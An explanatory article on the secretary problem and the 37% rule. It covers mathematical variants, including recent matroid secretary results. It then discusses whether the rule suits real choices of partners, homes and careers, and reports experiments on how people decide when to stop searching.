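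The 37% can therefore refer to time instead of the number of candidates, but only if arrivals are spread evenly. An employer who accepts applications for 100 days, each equally likely to arrive on any day, should wait until about day 37. If half of the applications tend to arrive at a steady rate over the first 20 days, the employer should wait until about day 15.

Despite its guarantee, this rule isn't the best for every n. In 2021 Gnedin pointed out a variant that does better whenever there are more than two candidates. If nobody arrives during the wait, the first person to come afterwards is automatically a record, so the variant skips them and takes the next record. But it always fails when there is only one candidate.

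Being able to go back to earlier candidates makes the task much easier. In a version that Samuels analyses, each candidate remains available for a fixed time. If this time is half the search period, the chooser doesn't need to pass over anyone at the start and gets the best candidate about 81% of the time. A cost for each interview favours stopping sooner, and Samuels notes that uncertainty about n has a similar effect.

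### When the chooser can take several

If an employer can hire up to r people and wants the highest total value, a good rule loses only a small share of the best possible total when r is large. In 2005 Robert Kleinberg showed that this share can shrink at least as fast as 1/√r as r grows.

Other limits on what can be chosen are harder to handle. Suppose a company is offered links between towns one at a time and may not buy links that form a loop. Whether it can buy a link then depends on which links it already has, as well as how many.

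Both limits are examples of a matroid, a type of rule about which sets of items are allowed. Under such a rule, someone who sees all the items can always find the most valuable allowed set by going through them from most to least valuable and taking each one the rule permits.

In 2007 Moshe Babaioff, Nicole Immorlica and Kleinberg conjectured that a chooser can achieve some fixed share of the best possible total for every matroid, even when the items arrive in random order and each decision is final. Their guarantee shrank as r, the size of the largest allowed set, grew. Later researchers found a guarantee that shrinks much more slowly, of order 1/(log log r), but nobody improved on that order for more than a decade.

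In the ordinary secretary problem, if no record has appeared since the cutoff, the post is still free when the best candidate arrives. In a matroid, earlier purchases can block a valuable item. *The Matroid Secretary Conjecture is True* (Singla, 2026) gives an example in which the company first observes and rejects links from a hub to towns A, B and C, each worth 1. Links A–B, B–C and C–A then arrive, each worth 2. Each of these would belong to the best set chosen from itself and the three rejected links, but all three together form a loop, so buying the first two blocks the third.

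Singla proved the conjecture in September 2026 with an algorithm that accepts each item of the ideal set with probability at least 1/4. It rejects about half of the items and uses them as a reference set. It then goes through all the items in a new random order, mixing the rejected ones with the new arrivals. When it reaches an item, it tries removing it from the reference set if it was rejected earlier, or adding it if it is new.

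Before each change to the reference set, the algorithm compares the set's most valuable allowed selection with and without the change. It makes the change only if every item it has already processed would stay in or out of that selection. It accepts a new item if it makes the change and the item is in the new selection. The accepted items are therefore always part of an allowed set, so they can never form a loop.

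An item from the ideal set has a 1/2 chance of avoiding the initial rejections. Adding it to the reference set pushes at most one other item out of the selection, and this blocks the new item only if the algorithm has already processed the other one. In a random order, the other item comes later with probability 1/2, which gives an overall chance of 1/4.

Because the rival depends on the algorithm's earlier decisions, those odds might no longer be even. Singla solved this by making every change to the reference set reversible. For any given order, the changes then only rearrange the equally likely starting sets, so the current reference set gives no information about the order.

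Better guarantees followed within the month. Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026), in *On the Strong Matroid Secretary Conjecture and Beyond*, independently proved a guarantee of 1/64 for every matroid and 1/e for linear matroids, a large class that includes both examples above. Chan, Lin and Wang (2026), in *A 3.1462-Competitive Algorithm for Matroid Secretary*, raised Singla's guarantee of 1/4 to about 0.318.

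Huang (2026), in *Settling the Matroid Secretary Problem*, then achieved 1/e for every matroid. (Singla and Huang both disclose that they found their algorithms while working with OpenAI's ChatGPT Astra.) Huang started with a procedure that nobody could carry out during a real search. It takes the best allowed set among the items that arrive before time 1/e and tracks how long each item stays in the best set as more arrive. The longer an item stays, the more likely the procedure is to keep it, and it always keeps an item that stays to the end. An item from the ideal set that arrives before time 1/e always stays to the end, so the procedure keeps each item in the ideal set with probability exactly 1/e.

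A real chooser has to decide on those early items before seeing what comes later. Huang's algorithm rejects everything before time 1/e, then accepts later items with probabilities chosen so that, at every moment, any given set of accepted items is exactly as likely as under the impossible procedure. Each item of the ideal set therefore has a 1/e chance of acceptance, which makes the algorithm e-competitive: on average, it obtains at least 1/e of the best possible total. No algorithm can guarantee more for every matroid, because choosing a single item is itself a matroid problem, and 1/e is the limit there.

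## Should anyone use the 37% rule to choose a partner, a home or a job?

The best-known case for using the 37% rule in everyday life is *Algorithms to Live By*, a 2016 bestseller by the writer Brian Christian and the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths. Freethink's *Mathematicians suggest the “37% rule” for life’s biggest decisions* quotes their advice to someone with a month to find a flat, which is to spend the first eleven days only looking, then put down a deposit on the first place that beats everything seen so far. Christian and Griffiths call this "the provably optimal solution".

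The 37% rule is optimal for someone who wants the single best flat of the month and counts every other flat as a failure. Nobody disputes the theorem, but people disagree about how many real choices are close enough to its assumptions.

### From theorem to advice

In November 2016, Business Insider ran a headline calling 26 the perfect age to get married. According to Scientific American, Michael Trick, now dean of Carnegie Mellon University in Qatar, had arrived at the same age when he applied the 37% rule in his twenties. He assumed he would date from 18 to 40 and meet potential partners at a steady rate. Since 37% of 22 years is about eight, he vowed that from 26 he would propose to the first woman he liked more than all his previous dates. He proposed to the first woman who met that standard, but she turned him down.

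The answer of 26 depends heavily on the starting and stopping ages he chose. Someone who expects to keep dating until 50 should wait until nearly 30, and someone who starts at 16 and stops at 40 should wait until just under 25. The age would also be lower for someone who meets most of their potential partners early.

Some versions of the advice misstate the rule. The World Economic Forum's *Looking for the ideal job?* tells job seekers that the best option is "the one you find 37% of the way through" the search. It tells employers to reject the first 37% of applicants and offer the job to the next one. Both versions omit the requirement that the chosen option be better than all the earlier ones. With 100 applicants, following either version finds the best one 1% of the time, compared with 37% for the actual rule.

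David Wees, who designs mathematics curricula, had a better case for using the rule. According to Scientific American, he was looking for a flat in a seller's market, where he had to commit at the viewing or lose the place to another buyer. He reckoned that he could see 26 flats before his six-month deadline, so he rejected the first ten and took the next one he preferred to all of those. (Passing over nine would have been better, but only by a twentieth of a percentage point.)

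Wees had a fair estimate of n and couldn't go back to a flat he had passed over. But he presumably wanted a good flat, even if it wasn't the best of the 26. In Bearden's model, where the payoff is the value of the chosen candidate, passing over the first ten would give an expected value of 0.76. Passing over four, in line with the √n rule, would raise that to 0.82 and cut the chance that no later flat is better than those passed over from 38% to 15%.

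### When there are only seven candidates

People have fewer serious relationships than flat viewings. For someone who expects to have time for seven, the best cutoff rule is to leave the first two partners and stay with the next one who is better than both. This finds the best of the seven 41% of the time. But there is a 29% chance (2/7) that the best was one of the first two, in which case the chooser ends up with the seventh.

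Lowering the bar after the looking phase, to accept anyone who is better than 90% of those before, changes nothing when there are seven candidates. A candidate must have at least ten predecessors to be better than 90% of them but not all.

Lowering the standard step by step as the end approaches works better. To get the lowest average rank from seven candidates, the chooser still passes over the first two. They then accept the third or fourth if that person is the best so far, the fifth if among the best two so far, and the sixth if among the best three. This lowers the average rank from 2.48 to 2.28 and the chance of reaching the seventh candidate from 33% to 15%.

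### Strephon's three refusals

The computer scientist Ernest Davis thinks the rule is entirely wrong as advice on marriage. His *Lousy advice to the love-lorn* (2017) tells the story of Strephon, who has 100 women to date and plans to pass over the first 37. He is smitten with the 17th, Chloe, but leaves her because there is an 83% chance that someone better is still to come. The 52nd, Phoebe, is even better than Chloe, but she turns him down because she prefers a man she dated earlier. The 98th, Daphne, is almost as good as Chloe, and there is only a 6% chance that either of the last two women is better than Daphne. Strephon rejects her too, because she can't be the best of the 100.

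Rejecting Daphne is the hardest decision to defend. She is the third best of the 98 women he has met and will probably be the third best of all 100, but in the secretary problem the payoff for choosing her is the same as for choosing the worst. Someone with that payoff would give up a guaranteed second-best partner for a 1% chance of the best and a 99% chance of the worst.

Davis says he cannot think of any choice for which this payoff is reasonable. He also points out that Strephon would never learn his payoff. If he married Chloe, it would be 1 or 0 depending on whether a woman he never met would have suited him better, although his marriage would be just as happy either way. The payoff does fit a bet like the game of googol, but not the choice of a partner or a flat, because in googol the players turn over the remaining slips at the end and one pays the other.

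Strephon might have been wrong to leave Chloe even if only the very best partner would do. He uses only her rank, so he ignores whether she is slightly or enormously better than the first 16 women. Davis argues that people who have seen a reasonable number of options know the usual range and can spot an extraordinary one. In the full-information problem, a chooser who knows the distribution would keep Chloe, with 83 women still to come, if she was in about the top 1%.

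### Partners who also choose

Phoebe's refusal illustrates a problem specific to courtship. Suppose that she too has passed over 37 men, and that her preferences are unrelated to Strephon's. The chance that she likes him more than all 37 is then 1/38. Davis estimates that Strephon will meet, on average, fewer than two women who are better than everyone in his own looking phase. Together, these figures give him less than a 5% chance of finding a match they both accept, so Davis predicts "a lot of unmarried people".

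In reality, people often like those who like them, which improves the odds, but they also tend to want the same partners as their rivals, which worsens them.

Refusals are easy to add to the model if they happen at random. Suppose each candidate turns down an offer with probability 1/2, and the chooser makes an offer to every record after a share x of the search has passed. Only half of the records now end the search. If the best candidate arrives at time z, the chance that the chooser is still looking is therefore √(x/z), where in the ordinary problem it is x/z. Averaging over z, and allowing for the best candidate's own possible refusal, gives

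success probability = √x − x.

This reaches its maximum of 1/4 at x = 1/4. If Trick had allowed for a 50% risk of refusal, he would have started proposing at about age 23 and a half.

The possibility of going back has the opposite effect. Suppose that candidates always accept an offer made on the spot, and that a chooser who finds nobody better by the end can return to the best person they passed over, who accepts with probability 1/2. This adds x/2 to the usual formula:

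success probability = −x ln x + x/2.

The best share of the search to spend looking is now 1/√e, or about 61%, and the chance of success is also about 61%. The podcast interview Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Brian Christian on computer science algorithms that tackle fundamental and universal problems*, gives the same figure for the share spent looking. On Trick's assumptions, the looking phase would now last until he was 31.

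These two changes move the age by more than seven years, and a real person would have to guess both probabilities. Davis considers the ban on going back one of the more superficial problems, which a technical change can fix. He thinks two-sided choice is much harder, because partners are "players engaged in much the same game". A fixed probability of refusal can't capture this, because Phoebe's answer depends on whom she has met and still expects to meet, and those men's behaviour depends on their own prospects.

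Christian and Griffiths acknowledge some of these difficulties. They write that the secretary problem "oversimplifies the search for love", and give Trick's rejected proposal and Kepler's return to an earlier candidate as examples.

### What the rule guarantees

Davis includes a point in the rule's favour, which he credits to Richard Cole. If no outcome is worth less than zero, the 1/e rule obtains on average at least 1/e of the best candidate's value, however the values are distributed. This is because the chooser gets the best candidate at least 1/e of the time, and the other outcomes can only add to the average.

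No rule that uses only relative ranks can guarantee a larger share of the best candidate's value for every n than the 1/e rule does, because all the other candidates might be worthless. The √n rule has a weaker guarantee, because its chance of finding the best falls towards zero as the number of candidates grows. So the 1/e rule makes some sense for someone who doesn't know how the values are distributed and fears that only one candidate is any good, but people looking for a flat are rarely in that position.

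Cole's condition that no outcome is worth less than zero is a serious restriction in marriage, where a bad match can be much worse than none. Suppose the best of 100 partners is worth 100 and each of the others is worth −100. Someone who follows the rule and has to marry the last candidate if nobody better appears loses about 26 on average. They could avoid this by staying single whenever a match would be worse than nothing, but they couldn't identify those matches from relative ranks alone.

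Christian defended the rule more loosely in the 2018 interview. He said that computer science sometimes gives explicit advice with a known success rate, and that in other cases the parallel may "hold more loosely" but still helps people understand the structure of a problem. On this view, people can learn from the secretary problem that early candidates help set a standard, without taking the 37% literally.

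Even the advice to look first has exceptions, such as the full-information problem. Christian himself gives another. Drivers who enter a car park next to the best spaces and spiral outwards should take the first free space they see. The spaces don't come in random order and every later one will be worse, so drivers learn nothing by looking first.

### The time that looking takes

The standard problem also treats a success on the last day as no worse than one on the first. This matters most for careers, because someone who finds the right job late has fewer years left to do it. Suppose that a person wants only the best job and values it in proportion to the working life that remains. If they pass over everything for a share x of their career, their expected payoff is

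−x ln x − x(1 − x).

The first term is the ordinary chance of success, and the second subtracts for the time that has passed when the search succeeds. The payoff is highest when x is about 0.20. In a 40-year career, that means looking for about eight years instead of nearly fifteen. The chance of finding the best job falls only from 37% to 32%. If the second-best job is also worth something, the case for settling early is even stronger.

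Two features of real careers favour a longer search. First, trying a job has benefits beyond giving a person a standard for judging the next one. *Career exploration*, from the social-impact careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that it also builds skills and other career capital, and can do good in the meantime. Second, people can often return to something they passed over. Washington University in St. Louis' *The Secretary Problem and Academic Careers* (2026) argues that academic careers resemble the versions of the problem that allow this more than the classic one. People can also leave a job they have accepted when a better one comes along.

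### How people search in experiments

Scientific American suggests that the 37% rule could improve people's decisions because they tend to stop searching too early. An early laboratory study, *Sequential Decision Making with Relative Ranks* (Seale and Rapoport, 1997), found the same tendency in the standard problem, where participants learn only relative ranks. Practice did not improve their results.

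In two experiments reported in *Sequential Observation and Selection with Rank-Dependent Payoffs*, Bearden, Rapoport and Murphy (2006) gave participants higher payoffs for better candidates, so that even a candidate who wasn't the best could be worth choosing. Participants still stopped earlier than the best rule for those payoffs, so a sensible willingness to settle for a good candidate may not fully explain why people stop too early. When asked to estimate probabilities, they overrated the early applicants and gave too little weight to the ones they hadn't yet seen.

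People do much better when they see actual values and can play repeatedly. In *Learning When to Stop Searching*, Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues (2019) studied an online game in which players opened boxes of money and tried to stop at the largest amount. The 6,537 players played 48,336 games, each with 7 or 15 boxes. The researchers didn't tell players how the amounts were distributed, but each player could learn the distribution because it stayed the same across their games.

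A player who knew the distribution and played perfectly would win 62.2% of games with 7 boxes and 59.9% with 15. The best rule using only relative ranks would win 41% and 39%. Players did worse than that in their first game, reached about that level by their second, and eventually came within five to ten percentage points of perfect play. Their win rate rose by about 25 percentage points over the first ten games. People who played at least seven games improved by much the same amount, so the rise wasn't simply due to weaker players quitting.

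The players also changed how they decided. In the first game, the model that best fitted their behaviour was one in which players ignore the amounts and stop with a fixed probability at each new maximum. From about the second or third game, they behaved as if they had a threshold that fell as fewer boxes remained, which is the form of the best rule. After four games with 7 boxes, their estimated thresholds were close to optimal.

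These players had no money at stake, and they saw the contents of every box after each game. In *Feedback Promotes Learning and Knowledge of the Distribution of Values Hinders Exploration*, Bugbee and Gonzalez (2024) varied what people learned after each choice. They paid 256 participants to play 50 games with ten boxes each, plus a small bonus for each win. Perfect play would have won 58% of the games.

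| Feedback after each game | Games won | Average number of boxes opened |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 3.8 |
| Whether the choice was right | 41% | 4.4 |
| Also where the largest value was, and how large | 46% | 5.0 |

A player using the best strategy would open just under six boxes on average, so all three groups stopped too early. Telling participants the distribution in advance made them search slightly less but didn't significantly change how often they won.

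With ten boxes, the best cutoff rule, which ignores the values, wins 39.9% of the time. In this game, it would have helped only the participants who never found out whether they had chosen well, because the other two groups won more often than that.

Hiring managers get some of the practice that Goldstein and colleagues' players had. By the 50th hire, a manager has seen hundreds of applicants and knows roughly what to expect. Someone choosing a spouse has far fewer attempts to learn from, and never finds out how the people they didn't meet would have compared.
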